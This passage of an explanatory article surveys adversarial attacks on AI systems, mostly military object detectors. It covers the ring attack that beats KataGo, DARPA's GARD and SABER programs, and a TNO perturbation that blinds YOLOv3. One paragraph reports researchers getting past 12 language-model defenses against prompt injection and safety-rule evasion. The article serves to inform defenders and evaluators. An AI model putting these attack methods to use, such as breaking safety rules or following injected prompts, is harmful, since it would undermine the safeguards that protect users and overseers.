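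Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each attack must be tailored to a particular defense. So when a defense survives a test, it may be strong, or the testers may not have thought of the right attack.

Attacks succeed even in the board game Go, where defenders seem to have much better conditions. The best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a defense need not reduce accuracy on ordinary positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that play Go badly but still beat KataGo, a leading program. They win mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which they then capture. Many professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before. A military model could likewise work well for years without anyone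 discovering such a flaw.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses for such programs, and none withstood newly trained attackers:

- **Practice on the known attack.** KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games. That training took 8% of the computing power spent on the defense.
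- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The program learned to beat each attacker in turn. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, then won 81% of games when the program searched at moderate depth. It did worse when the program searched more deeply.
- **A different kind of network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and the ring attack still worked.

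Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. Human players easily learn to defend against all of them, but the program had apparently learned to recognize only particular rings, not the general pattern.

Defenses for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against prompt injection and against attempts to make models break their safety rules. Their attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

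These results don't prove that every defense fails. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, and they stress that some versions of these techniques might still help. But Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can get past a defense, because an attacker needs only one that does.

### GARD, SABER and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

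DARPA's first large program on the problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. It aimed to supply the missing theory of what makes a model vulnerable and which properties would make it more robust. In 2020, its manager, Bruce Draper, told FlightGlobal about two practical approaches. One was to combine a camera with other sensors, such as radar and lidar. The other was adversarial training, in which developers "take the attack you anticipate" and make it part of the training, but the Go programs failed against attacks that nobody had anticipated.

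GARD's best-known products are tools for testing defenses, including Armory, a platform for running the same attacks on different defenses, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses that IBM had started. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot had earlier released a similar library, CleverHans, because a defense can look strong only because its designers programmed the attack badly. Standard attacks prevent that mistake, but defenses also need to be tested against an attacker who adapts to them.

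In April 2020, DARPA also asked for attacks that could disrupt machine vision systems without knowledge of their design or training data.

In SABER, GARD's successor, a red team attacks whole vehicles, and the attacks are scored with the formula given in the first section. Suppose the formula weights the performance the vehicle keeps at 0.5, and time and cost at 0.25 each. A laboratory's attack that slows a vehicle to 20% of its normal speed but rates 0.8 for both time and cost scores 2. A crude attack that slows it only to 50% but rates 0.1 for both time and cost scores 3.3.

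The Army can learn from a high score that a vehicle is exposed. To find out whether a defense helps, the red team would have to attack the vehicle again with the defense in place and adapt its methods to that defense. DARPA does not appear to have published results from SABER's exercises.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, lists spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. It requires designers to minimize the chance and consequences of failures that could lead a weapon to attack unintended targets. It also calls for realistic tests to show that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures.

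This is close to what researchers recommend, but the directive sets no pass mark, so testers have to decide how many kinds of decoy to try and how often the weapon may mistake one for a real target. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone whose detector misses a tank, even if a commander relies on that drone.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version was still in force in early 2026 but may have changed since.

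### The defenders' best case

The attackers in these studies had advantages that a wartime enemy often lacks. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues knew the models' weights, and the attackers of the Go program could query it as often as they liked. An army can try to deny an enemy both, which is probably the best reason to expect military defenses to do better than the published ones.

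In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch organization TNO examined what happens if secrecy fails. They used full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector to compute a faint pattern that covers the whole picture, then tested it on video of military and civilian vehicles filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 meters away. A pattern computed only from pictures taken at 1,500 meters cut the detector's mean average precision at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. A pattern computed from two vehicles did equally well against the other seven.

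The enemy in this study needs access twice, once to copy the model and once to insert the pattern into the camera's video. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because military systems have several layers of security. But they also list ways to get in, such as an insider at a partner organization, theft, an infected software update, and reverse engineering of captured hardware. Small drones are especially hard to protect because they often crash in enemy territory, and one captured drone may expose the model used on thousands of others.

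Secrecy is also less useful if attacks transfer between models, as they did in RAND's test on small pictures. Paint, nets and decoys require no inside knowledge.

A second defense is to detect suspicious inputs. Software can check whether a picture could have come from a real camera, for example by looking for neighboring pixels with impossibly high contrast. This may catch a pattern that an intruder has added to a video stream, but it is unlikely to catch a printed patch or a painted truck, because the camera actually photographed it. Some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied try to detect adversarial examples, and adaptive attackers got past those too.

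Software can also watch for attackers who probe a model with many queries. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that adaptive attacks had already bypassed Blacklight, then the leading defense of this kind. An enemy who practices on its own substitute model sends no queries for the defender to notice.

Detecting attacks by looking for odd results is also difficult. Keri Pearlson of MIT told FlightGlobal that people use AI "to find needles in haystacks", so an unexpected answer does not mean that something is wrong. A missile launcher reported where nobody expected one could be a decoy or an important discovery.

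If a defense fails, the army can retrain the model, but how much this helps depends on how fast it can do so. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage every 20 days, and the army needs 5 days to notice and 5 more to retrain the detector and send it to every drone. The detector is then vulnerable half the time. If the whole process takes more than 20 days, let alone the six months that Schuyler Moore mentioned, the army never catches up.

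Even fast retraining may fix too little. In the Dutch test with branches, nets and covers, retraining recovered less than half of the lost performance. In Go, attackers needed only a fraction of the defender's computing power to find a new way to win, and soldiers can repaint a vehicle without any computing power. But an enemy that has to repaint its trucks every three weeks has less time to drive them, and it can't easily tell whether its latest pattern still works.

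Human review is the oldest safeguard and the hardest for an attacker to plan around, because people and detectors tend to make different mistakes. Draper told FlightGlobal that "what spoofs them is different from what spoofs us". For example, a person still recognizes a truck that has been striped to fool a detector.

How much human review helps depends on which pictures people look at. In RAND's scenario, analysts checked only what the software flagged, so they could reject a decoy that the detector had mistaken for a tank but would never see the picture of a tank it had missed. Van Lier and colleagues designed their pattern to be nearly invisible so that an operator watching the video would not suspect an attack. The vehicles would still be visible, but a vehicle 4 kilometers away is easy to overlook, and operators use detectors because searching video for hours is exhausting. An army could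 have analysts also check a random sample of the unflagged pictures, but that would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.
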